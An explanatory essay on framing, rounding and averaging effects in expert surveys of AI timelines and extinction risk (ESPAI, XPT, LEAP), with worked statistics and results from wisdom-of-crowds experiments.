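When two wordings of the same question produce different average answers, their biases differ by the size of the gap, so at least one bias must be half the gap or more. If one wording produces an average of 40% and the other 60%, at least one average is off by ten points or more. Surveying ten times as many people would measure the gap more precisely but would not remove it. Agreement between two wordings is weaker evidence about bias, since both may have the same bias.

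### Years or probabilities

ESPAI's timing questions ask half of the respondents for years and half for probabilities. An expert who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked about a 50% chance and "50%" when asked about 20 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, describes the formats as logically equivalent except that they pick out different points on a person's probability curve. Yet the format affected answers to every prediction question in that survey, and it affected answers in the pilot studies too.

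In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers who answered in years gave timelines 57% shorter than those who answered in probabilities. An event that seemed 50 years away to those answering in probabilities would seem about 21 years away to those answering in years. Researchers with first degrees from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with first degrees from North America. When the regression included both format and background, only format had a statistically significant effect.

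The 2023 ESPAI survey produced a similar ratio. Grace and colleagues report that the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away for people who gave years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities, or about 2040 and 2057. At least one format is therefore off by eight and a half years or more. The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two into one curve.

This 17-year gap is larger than the much-discussed 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The format does not explain that drop, because even 34 years is less than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. Grace and colleagues also found a statistically significant drop when they compared only people who gave years in the two surveys. Keeping the wording constant can therefore reveal a change of opinion even if the answers are too high or too low overall.

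Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate. Regressive bias does not readily explain the gap, because a pull towards 50% flattens a person's curve without moving the year at which it crosses 50%. The dates may act as a hint, though this is only a guess. For HLMI, respondents saw 10, 20 and 40 years, and someone who had been thinking of 15 years might conclude that sensible people take 40 seriously. The format with fixed probabilities may also contain hints.

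Some answers were plain mistakes. In 2023, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell for later dates, although the chance that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. Others wrote a calendar year such as 2033 where the question called for a number of years. The researchers removed the impossible answers and converted the calendar years.

### Tasks or occupations

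ESPAI also has two questions about when machines will outperform people at everything. The HLMI question is about every task, while the "full automation of labor" question is about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the other.

| Survey | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation | Gap |
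| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The experts expect full automation to come after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is even odder than the size of the gap. If occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

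The HLMI question also told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, while the occupations question did not. Some respondents to the occupations question may have allowed for a war or a ban, but this can't explain much of the gap. The averaged curve for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it should be at roughly 30% in 2037. The curve for occupations reaches only 10% in 2037. If disruption alone explained the difference, respondents would have to see about a two-thirds chance of a disruption that blocks automation within 14 years.

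The preceding questions are a more promising explanation. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Someone who has just thought of a job that seems very hard to automate, perhaps her own, will probably give a later date for all jobs.

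Respondents may also have understood the words differently. Grace and colleagues suggest that "occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does, or that respondents were thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility. A co-author of the LEAP report said in an online discussion of its methods that people can reasonably dispute whether automating all tasks amounts to automating all occupations. To the extent that respondents had different events in mind, the 69-year gap does not measure bias. AI Impacts could learn more by giving a random half of the occupation group the HLMI assumption and leaving out the list of jobs.

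The choice of question also affects how much opinion seems to have changed. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the one for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, while the dates for 32 narrower milestones moved only one year earlier on average.

### 5% or 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger framing effect among the public, in a survey of 912 college graduates that it ran alongside the XPT. When respondents answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute asked the same sample for answers in the form "1 in X" and showed them ten example probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction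 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The median answer for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000. That is a drop of only five percentage points, but an equal rise in log-odds would take 5% to 99.998%. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of more than 800.

The ratio between the two risks hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in one format and 50% in the other. Respondents seem to have been fairly consistent about how dangerous AI is compared with everything else that might end humanity, without having a steady idea of how large any of these risks is.

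The institute changed the response format and added the examples at the same time, so the result does not show which mattered. Both could work through anchoring, the tendency of an answer to drift towards a number the person has just seen or has in mind. One argument is that percentages push answers up because people mostly see them in cases such as elections, where the chances run from about 5% to 95%, whereas they mostly see odds in cases such as lotteries. A chance of 0.1% also sounds lower than 1 in 1,000, although they are equal. Someone who means "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 1% or 5% when asked for a percentage, but 1 in 10 million when asked for odds.

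The other possible explanation is that the examples influenced the answers. People who have just read about lightning and future presidents may judge extinction by comparison with them, and the median for extinction was close to the figure for presidents. Two more groups would help test this. One would see the same rare events with their chances given as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and answer in percentages. The other would see only familiar chances, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die, and answer in odds. If the answers fell sharply only in the group that saw rare events, the examples would be the cause.

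Even then, we would not know which answers were better, because the examples may anchor people but may also help them understand what a very small number means. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes how people mostly treat very unlikely events as impossible but give them too much weight once asked about them. Any survey on extinction has to ask about it, which could inflate the answers in either format.

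The 5% figure has appeared in more than one sample. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports an online survey of 395 Americans whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. But finding the same figure again is not evidence against a bias caused by the response format.

It is also unclear whether experts would react the same way, and there seems to be no published experiment that tests this on them. One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still be very large. In the XPT, the median probability of AI-caused extinction was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If odds and examples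 lowered the experts' figure by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000, the results would be about 1 in 330,000 and 1 in 260,000, and the well-known disagreement between the two groups would almost vanish.

### Whether researchers mean 5% when they write it

AI Impacts responds to the suspicion that researchers in its own survey write 5% when they mean something like 0.01%. It first argues that a person who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. That is a convincing argument against rounding as the explanation. But the college graduates' median was 5% in one format and less than 0.00001% in the other, so rounding can't be the only way to arrive at 5%.

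AI Impacts also asks what the higher answers would mean if 5% stands for less than 1%. Would 10% stand for less than 2%, and what would 50% stand for? Nearly half of the researchers gave at least 10%. It would be strange if all of them were confused, and also strange if many people really believed 10% or more and hardly anyone believed about 5%. This is a better argument because the critic has to explain the whole range of answers, not only the median.

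People who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave a median estimate of 9%, although AI Impacts argues that they should have come across other small risks by now and lowered their estimates. Worry may have led them to the subject, however. AI Impacts' stronger points are that it knows of only one case in which estimates collapsed when people gave odds instead of percentages, and that the lower estimates may be no more reliable.

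ESPAI's own variations in wording provide further evidence. Every respondent divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely bad outcome, one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |
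| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

AI Impacts takes the similar medians as a sign that the result is robust. The similarity does show that no single phrase produced the 5%, but all four questions used percentages, so it does not address the main worry, which is that the percentage scale itself may have affected the answers.

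The table also shows signs of bias. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should get a lower answer. It got a higher one, and the gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2022, the medians were also 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one. Naming a mechanism may make the disaster easier to imagine.

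Asking people to divide 100% among five outcomes seems to lower the probability they give the worst one. "Extremely bad" should cover at least as much as extinction or disempowerment, apart from catastrophes that happen without HLMI, yet its mean was only 9%. People may find it harder to give the worst outcome 50% when they have to leave room for four others. The medians show almost none of this difference.

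### Round numbers

The median answer was 5% on the general question and 10% on the question about control, but the share of respondents who gave at least 10% differed by only four percentage points, at 47% and 51%. Because people tend to choose round numbers such as 5%, 10% and 50%, this small difference moved the median from one popular answer to the next and doubled it.

Rounding hardly matters in the middle of the scale. If beliefs are spread evenly and everyone rounds to the nearest 5%, the error has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points (the width of the step divided by √12). Rounding to the nearest 10% doubles this to 2.9 points. Both are small compared with the occasion noise of 7 points in the earlier example.

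Rounding can bias answers near zero. People who round to the nearest multiple of five report beliefs of 3% and 7% both as 5%, although the odds differ by a factor of about 2.4. A belief of 1% would round to 0%, which *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of researchers and the public, defines in its instructions as certainty that the event will never occur. If everyone on a panel believed 1%, used only multiples of five and refused to call the event impossible, they would all answer 5%, with no noise and a bias of four points.

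*Variation in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between 3% and 6% of the XPT forecasts on four extinction questions were exactly zero, and that superforecasters gave at least two thirds of these. The zeros were presumably tiny probabilities rounded down. AI Impacts suspects that many entries of 0% and 1% in its survey were also rounded. Replacing those entries with the unrounded values would leave the median unchanged and barely move the mean.

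An answer of 50% can mean either an even chance or "I have no idea". Suppose 90 people in a group of 100 answer 5% and the other ten answer 50% because they don't know. The median stays at 5%, but the mean rises to 9.5%. Such answers could explain some of the gap between ESPAI's median of 5% and its mean of 16.2%, though many researchers sincerely give high estimates.

Researchers can also impose rounding by offering ranges. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event on AI risk, which adapted ESPAI's general extinction question and offered ranges as answers. The median answer before the event was 40–60%. The width of that range can account for at most ten points of the 45-point gap between its midpoint of 50% and ESPAI's median of 5%. The surveys also differed in other ways, since the audience had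 chosen to attend, the event took place more than two years after ESPAI, and the wording was slightly different. The list of ranges may have made the middle one look normal, but only randomly assigning respondents to the two formats could show that.

### A share of the panel reported as a probability

In its first survey, LEAP described three scenarios, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these figures as the probabilities that the average expert gave to the scenarios.

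In a November 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard used the comparison that forecasting a candidate will win 55% of the vote in a national election is different from giving her a 55% chance of winning. A second forum writer, titotal, then calculated how much the two numbers could differ.

Let p be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid. Let a be the share of the panel that she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share that she expects to choose "rapid" if it isn't. Then

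expected share = pa + (1 − p)b.

Suppose p is 23%, a is 86% and b is 20%. The expected share is 0.23 × 0.86 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 35%. That is the best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, as titotal says it does. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share the expert expects in the more likely case. An expert whose probability is 23% could therefore answer 35% or 20%, depending on how she thinks forecasts are scored.

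Readers of the survey need to work backwards from the reported share to the belief, using p = (share − b)/(a − b). The result depends heavily on how reliable the expert thinks the panel is.

| Panel choosing "rapid" if it is (a) | Panel choosing "rapid" if it isn't (b) | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 86% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

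The original report was right only if experts expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, or if the errors happened to cancel. When a is 1 − d and b is d, the formula matches the one for regressive bias, except that the errors come from mistaken panellists rather than misread memories.

A footnote in the original report added to the confusion by describing a third quantity, which titotal reads as the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. If the expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance thinks the panel will mostly choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% when progress is rapid and 20% when it isn't, her answer should be 36%. If she thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, her answer should be 28%.

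Bouchard's claim that a predicted share can't reveal a probability goes too far. Asking for a share works as the institute intended when everyone can recognise the event. Bouchard imagined asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted, and argued that someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance would answer 100%, since nearly all of them will agree. But with squared-error scoring, that person's best answer is 51%, because the share will be either 0% or 100%. AI progress is harder to judge, and in 2030 the panel may well disagree about which scenario came true.

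The institute asked about the panel because researchers can count its votes and reward accurate predictions of them, while nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress". Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that the question separates a stubborn expert's own view from what she expects her colleagues to say. But titotal objected that an answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and sees an even chance of rapid progress, or from someone who thinks the panel will choose at random.

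By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change in its announcement of LEAP. Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that it did not invalidate the rest of the results.

The corrected description of the 23% matches the question as written, but respondents may have understood the question differently. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to predict. At least one superforecaster admitted giving his own probabilities for the scenarios. If most of the panel did the same, the original description was more accurate.

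Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that this could anchor respondents to high expectations. One of the report's authors replied that outcomes slower than the scenario still count as "slow" because panellists choose the best match, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Measuring any anchoring would require a second version of the question with a less ambitious slow scenario.

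To solve this, titotal proposed asking experts directly for the probability of each scenario and, separately, how they expect the panel to vote. The first question would show what experts believe, and answers to the second could still be scored against the votes. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey repeated the Technological Richter Scale question and also asked panellists for their timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario.

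## What averaging removes, within one expert and across many

Averaging in one more answer usually removes more noise if the answer comes from a new expert than if it comes from one who has already answered.

### A second answer or a second expert

Suppose that expert i, on her jth attempt at a question, answers

answer = t + B + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ.

As before, t is the right answer. B is the bias that all the experts share, uᵢ is expert i's lasting deviation from the group, and vᵢⱼ is a chance deviation that varies from day to day. The lasting deviations average zero across experts and have variance τ². They make up the level noise and the stable part of the pattern noise. The chance deviations also average zero, and their variance, σ², is the occasion noise.

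Now average the answers of n experts who each answer T times. Every answer contains B, so the average contains all of it. The average also contains the mean of n lasting deviations, with variance τ²/n, and the mean of nT accidents, with variance σ²/(nT). If these errors are independent, the cross terms average zero and

expected squared error = B² + τ²/n + σ²/(nT).

Averaging one expert's repeated answers reduces only occasion noise, while averaging across more experts also reduces the variation between experts. Neither reduces the squared bias, B². The table is based on an assumed bias of 10 percentage points, a standard deviation of 15 points between experts and occasion noise of 10 points.

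| Answers in the average | Bias | Between experts | Occasion noise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One expert, once | 100 | 225 | 100 | 425 |
| One expert, twice | 100 | 225 | 50 | 375 |
| One expert, without limit | 100 | 225 | 0 | 325 |
| Two experts, once each | 100 | 112.5 | 50 | 262.5 |
| A hundred experts, once each | 100 | 2.25 | 1 | 103.25 |

Two experts who answer once do better than one who answers for ever. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, work out how many people it takes to match one person's unlimited repeats. The two are equal when (τ² + σ²)/n = τ², which gives

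n = 1 + σ²/τ².

Here, averaging one expert's repeated judgements reduces error as much as averaging single judgements from 1.44 people. It could reduce error more than averaging single judgements from two people only if the expert's own judgements varied more from day to day than experts' judgements vary from one another.

The last term of the error formula depends only on the total number of answers, so for a fixed total, asking more people always gives a lower expected error than asking the same people again. The expected error is 127.5 with two answers from each of ten experts and 116.25 with one answer from each of twenty. A panel as large as LEAP's would gain little from either more experts or repeat answers. With these figures and 339 experts, a second round of answers would lower the expected error only from 100.96 to 100.81, though it would still be useful for measuring occasion noise.

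### Errors that experts share

On a single question, B is a fixed number. Over many questions, a panel's shared error might be +10 on one and −10 on the next, so the panel has no overall lean. Averaging more experts doesn't reduce these errors either, and across many questions they show up as a correlation between the experts' errors.

Let each expert's error have variance s², and let any two experts' errors have correlation ρ. Squaring the sum of n errors produces n terms that average s² and n(n − 1) terms that average ρs². Dividing by n² gives

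variance of the average error = s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

As n grows, this falls towards a floor of ρs². If the shared error in the example varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, s² is 425, 100 of which is shared by any two experts. The correlation between their answers is 100/425, or about 0.24, and the floor is 100, the same as before. Two answers from one expert also share her lasting deviation, so their correlation is 325/425, or about 0.76, and the floor is 325.

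Shared errors can keep the error of an average high however many judges it includes. If judges' errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.4, the average of a crowd of any size is no more accurate than the average of 2.5 judges (1/ρ) with independent errors. That would apply to the 2,778 respondents of the 2023 ESPAI survey as much as to a panel of fifty. The usual margin of error for a survey average doesn't include these shared errors, because it measures how much the average would change with a different sample of the same population, and the new sample would share them too.

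### Second guesses about airports, dates and pearls

Psychologists have mostly studied repeated answers by asking about quantities that the researchers can look up. In 2008, Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Without warning, they asked for a second, different guess either immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the study with Belgian students in *Measuring the crowd within again*, after preregistering their plan.

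An identity helps in reading the results. For two guesses a and b and a true value y,

((a + b)/2 − y)² = ½(a − y)² + ½(b − y)² − ¼(a − b)².

The squared error of the average of two guesses is the mean of their squared errors, minus a quarter of the squared gap between them. The last column below gives that reduction, calculated from the published errors. All errors are in squared percentage points.

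| Study and delay | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of both | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vul and Pashler, no delay | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 89 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 129 |
| Steegen and colleagues, no delay | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 61 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 86 |

In all four groups the average was more accurate than either guess. Steegen and colleagues call the evidence on whether waiting helps mixed. Averaging improved on the first guess by twice as much with a three-week delay as without one in the original study (95 against 47), but by hardly more in the replication (50 against 48). The last column suggests why waiting helped so little in the replication. Guesses three weeks apart differed more in both studies, as the theory predicts, but in the replication the delayed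 second guess was also much worse than the first, which cancelled the benefit. Asking people for a different guess must also have created some of the gap between guesses, so these figures overstate natural occasion noise.

A person can try to make her second guess more independent of her first without waiting between them. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half then simply answered again. The others saw their first answers and were told to assume that each was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and give a new estimate. Averaging the two guesses reduced the typical error by 0.3% for those who simply answered again and by 4.1% for those given the instructions. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's first guess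 reduced it by 7.1%.

The instruction may turn part of a person's lasting deviation in the error formula into variation that averaging can remove, because she draws on knowledge she ignored the first time. Of the 50 students who received the instruction, 12 became less accurate. The instructed students also had a different incentive, because only they knew that the better of their two guesses would count, so Herzog and Hertwig ran a further group with that incentive and no instruction. Its gain was 0.7%. *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, a critique co-written by John Antonakis, questioned whether the method works. In their reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list the critique among the studies that support averaging one's own guesses, so the dispute is about how much the instruction adds.

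The largest data set comes from a Dutch casino chain, which invited visitors in three successive years to guess how many small objects, such as imitation pearls, were in a giant champagne glass. Whoever came closest shared €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses. Because the guesses were very skewed, they measured errors on a logarithmic scale. They found that the variance between people was about twice the variance within a person, so a person's unlimited repeats were worth only about 1.5 people. (They shuffled the order of each person's guesses for this estimate, because players also improved with practice.)

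Averaging two guesses from the same player reduced error more when the guesses were further apart in time. Guesses entered together had a correlation above 0.8, and averaging them reduced the squared error by 16–18%. With more than five weeks between guesses, the correlation was about 0.5 and the reduction about 30%. The players chose their own delays, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't. The researchers also fitted a model in which part of the similarity between two guesses fades with time, and found that this part halved about every eight days. If experts' memories of a forecast fade at the same rate, about 30% of the temporary similarity would remain after two weeks, and a retest then would still understate their occasion noise. Even with an unlimited delay, averaging one player's guesses would reduce error no more than averaging single guesses from two different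 players.

The casino guesses also had a large shared error. In 2015 the players made 407,622 guesses, and their geometric mean was 86% too high. Adding more guesses from similar visitors would not have reduced that error.

Experts may gain less from averaging their own repeated guesses than these players did. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. Averaging a person's own guesses helped. A second group first did 12 practice rounds with feedback, which cut the squared error of a first guess to about a fifth. Each person's guesses then varied so little that averaging them no longer helped, though averaging across people still did. But AI experts get no such practice on long-range forecasts, so their repeated judgements may vary more.

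### When the answer is a probability

Averaging two guesses at a quantity works best when one is too high and the other too low. If the true date is 1800, guesses of 1780 and 1810 average to 1795, which is closer than either. Probabilities can't fall on both sides of the answer when researchers score them against what occurred, because the outcome counts as 0 or 1. If an expert gives an event 60% one day and 80% the next, and it happens, she was too low both times. Her average of 70% misses by 30 points, which is also the average of her two misses of 40 and 20 points.

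The Brier score still improves because it squares the errors. Her two answers score 0.16 and 0.04, for a mean of 0.10, while their average of 70% scores 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is a quarter of the squared gap between the answers, which matches the identity. Averaging two different probabilities therefore always gives a better Brier score than choosing between them at random would give on average, whether they come from one person or two, and the gain depends only on how far apart they are.

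Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues, in *How the “Wisdom of the Inner Crowd” Can Boost Accuracy of Confidence Judgments*, used three data sets to test whether averaging one person's repeated confidence judgments makes them more accurate. One covered the populations of American cities and another the sizes of shapes and lengths of lines, which students judged twice, a week apart. The third was a new online experiment with general knowledge questions. In all three, averaging a person's two judgments gave better Brier scores than the first alone, even though the two were similar, with median correlations from 0.5 to 0.85.

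The new experiment also tested telling people to assume that their first answer was wrong. This instruction lowered the median correlation from 0.85 to 0.77. The gain from averaging appeared somewhat larger than for people who just answered again, but the uncertainty interval for the difference just barely included zero. The evidence for the instruction is therefore weaker for probabilities than for historical dates.

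Keeping the more confident of a person's two answers, instead of averaging them, usually made the Brier score worse. On questions that mislead most people, such as whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, those who are wrong tend to be more confident than those who are right. People were more confident in answers that more people agreed on, whether or not those answers were correct.

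### Judges with separate evidence

Averaging one expert's repeated probabilities only removes noise. When the probabilities come from different experts, averaging can also combine their knowledge, because each may know something the others don't.

Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false, and each judge privately consults a source that is right 70% of the time. A judge whose source says "true" answers 70%, and one whose source says "false" answers 30%. Each judge is perfectly calibrated. If the statement is true, about 70% of a large crowd will answer 70% and the rest will answer 30%, for an average of 58%. If it is false, the average will be 42%. The average therefore shows almost with certainty whether the statement is true, but anyone who reads the 58% as a probability will be far too cautious. With only three judges, a statement that all of them put at 70% is true 93% of the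 time.

Suppose all the judges consult the same source, which is right 70% of the time, and differ only by random slips. Their average settles at 70% when the source indicates that the statement is true and at 30% when it indicates that the statement is false. This average is calibrated, but even with a thousand judges it contains no more information than the source. The same is true of the average of a thousand answers from one judge.

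Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, tested this contrast. Their model is

Rⱼ = gⱼ(Xⱼ, Eⱼ).

Rⱼ, the probability that judge j reports, is a function gⱼ of Xⱼ and Eⱼ. Xⱼ is her base confidence, which is the confidence a flawless search of her memory would give her. Eⱼ is random error in searching and in choosing a number. At one extreme, the judges' base confidences are independent once we know whether the statement is true. At the other, all judges have the same base confidence X and only their errors differ.

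The researchers derived three predictions:

1. When judges answer general knowledge questions, where their knowledge differs, the average will become much better at separating true statements from false ones as the group grows, and calibration will move towards underconfidence.
2. When all the judges have the same information, averaging will separate true from false only a little better, and calibration will settle at some level that may or may not be good.
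3. Averaging two people will separate true from false better than averaging one person's two answers, and will leave less overconfidence.

In the model with independent base confidence, the probability that a statement is true approaches 1 if the average is above 50% and 0 if it is below. The proof needs further assumptions, chiefly that the judges' errors are independent and that their answers are symmetric between true and false statements.

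### Countries, skeletons and cities

To test the first prediction, Ariely and colleagues reanalysed answers from 60 Swedish students to 120 questions about randomly chosen pairs of countries, such as which has the larger population. The students' knowledge overlapped, with an average correlation of 0.40 between two students' answers. In the table, lower calibration errors and higher separation scores are better. The Brier score is 0.25 plus the calibration error minus the separation score.

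| Students in the average | Brier score | Calibration error | Separation of true and false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.174 | 0.009 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.153 | 0.022 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 0.148 | 0.034 | 0.136 |
| 12 | 0.146 | 0.042 | 0.146 |
| 60 | 0.142 | 0.056 | 0.164 |

Individual students were well calibrated, and averaging made calibration six times worse because the averages were too close to 50%. But the averages separated true statements from false ones so much better that the Brier score still improved. Averaging six students gave most of the gain.

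For the second prediction, the researchers used an experiment in which people judged from a bone-density number whether imaginary skeletons were male. Everyone had the same training and saw the same numbers, and the true probabilities followed from how the experimenters generated the numbers. Individual answers scattered widely around those probabilities, while averages of 20 people's answers lay close to them. A measure of how well the answers separated men from women rose only from 0.945 to 0.988, so averaging removed the scatter but added almost no information. The good calibration was specific to this task, and other experiments with shared evidence have found worse calibration.

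Testing the third prediction required people who answered twice. In a new experiment, 64 volunteers in North Carolina judged the probability of statements that one American city was larger than another, then judged every statement again later in the session. They earned more for better probabilities.

| Answers | Brier score | Calibration error | Separation of true and false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
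| One answer | 0.252 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Average of one person's two answers | 0.250 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Average of two people's answers | 0.234 | 0.034 | 0.051 |

Averaging answers from two people did better than averaging two answers from one person, as predicted, although the correlations looked similar, at 0.66 within a person and 0.57 between people. They looked similar partly because the researchers computed the 0.57 from each person's averaged answers, which contain less noise than single answers. The usual correction gives about 0.47 for single answers.

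However, the gain of 0.002 from averaging one person's two answers looks too small. By the identity for averages, it implies that the two answers were typically about 9 points apart. Answers with a correlation of 0.66 and a standard deviation of about 30 points, which is roughly what the other scores imply, would be about 25 points apart, for a gain of about 0.015. Litvinova and colleagues reanalysed the city data along with other data and did find an improvement. The advantage of a second person may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

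Averaging also improved these volunteers' calibration, although it had worsened the Swedish students'. In both groups, it moved the judgements towards 50%. This brought the overconfident volunteers close to the right level of confidence, but it made the students underconfident because their confidence had already been about right.

### Questions that fool everyone

Ariely and colleagues also report how often the average was on the correct side of 50%. They compare their data with simulations by Johnson, Budescu and Wallsten, who chose the correlation between the simulated judges.

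| Judges in the average | Simulation, correlation 0.30 | Simulation, correlation 0.60 | Random country questions (0.40) | Country questions chosen by people (0.30) | City questions (0.57) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 72% | 82% | 65% | 65% |
| 6 or 8 | 88% | 82% | 90% | 71% | 69% |
| 30 or 32 | 93% | 84% | 93% | 75% | 70% |
| 60 or 64 | – | – | 95% | 75% | 71% |

In the simulations, averaging helps less when the correlation between judges is higher, as the formula for correlated errors would suggest. The country questions that twelve volunteers had picked as good tests of general knowledge do not fit this pattern. The correlation between judges was only 0.30, yet averages of 60 judges were on the wrong side a quarter of the time, no better than averages of 30.

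The researchers suspect that choosing questions to test people creates a dependence that an ordinary correlation does not measure. Some of the questions probably resembled the one about Sydney, where most people share a misleading clue. If three quarters of the questions have helpful clues and the rest have misleading ones, a large crowd will get the first kind right and the second wrong, however many more people join it.

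Questions about advanced AI aren't a random sample of forecasting questions. Researchers ask them because they are important, difficult and disputed. A modest correlation between experts on a range of forecasts would therefore not rule out a large shared error on extinction.

### What AI experts have in common

Nobody seems to have measured how much evidence AI experts share, so where they fall between the two extremes is a matter of judgement. Because they read many of the same papers and see the same benchmark scores and announcements, a panel of them resembles the people judging skeletons, whose average was a less noisy version of what each of them already believed.

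Experts can read the same paper and notice different things. Ariely and colleagues argue that judgements can be independent because experts interpret evidence differently, as well as because they use different sources. They expect independence to be more common for unique events than for repeated ones with known frequencies. Some of LEAP's panellists work in AI companies and may have unpublished information. The overlap in experts' information should also vary by question, and it is probably large for next year's benchmark scores, since most of the evidence on them is public.

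Ariely and colleagues' advice to decision makers depends on this overlap. If it is slight, they should treat the probability as considerably more extreme than the average. Some pooling rules make this correction, called extremizing, automatically. If the overlap is large, the probability may be close to the average. LEAP's median of 62% for a deadly or very costly AI-driven event could therefore indicate a probability near 62% or one much higher.

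For small probabilities, the average alone doesn't even show whether it should be adjusted up or down. In the experiments, half the statements were true, so an answer below 50% was evidence against a statement. Suppose instead that two experts start from a 1% chance of some catastrophe, and each finds independent evidence that raises it to 5%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about 5.2, so someone who had both would reach about 22%, well above the average of 5%. If the experts had started from 20% and each found independent evidence that lowered it to 5%, the combined answer would be below 5%.

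When evidence is spread among many people, the bias term B also includes the error from averaging their judgements instead of combining their evidence, so an average can be biased even if no expert has made a mistake. In the example of the private sources, the best use of all the evidence gives an answer close to 100% for a true statement. The crowd's average of 58% therefore has a bias of about −42 points, even though every judge used her own evidence perfectly.

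Sharing information makes each expert better informed, but it can also make the group's errors more alike. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings, and worked with the site on experiments that randomly varied what users could see. According to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the data covered 2,516 users and 2,147 earnings releases, and Estimize found that forecasts were clearly better as a set when users couldn't see each other's estimates. Companies announce earnings within months, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI forecasts. Organisers of an AI survey can hide its running results from respondents, but respondents may already know what earlier surveys found.

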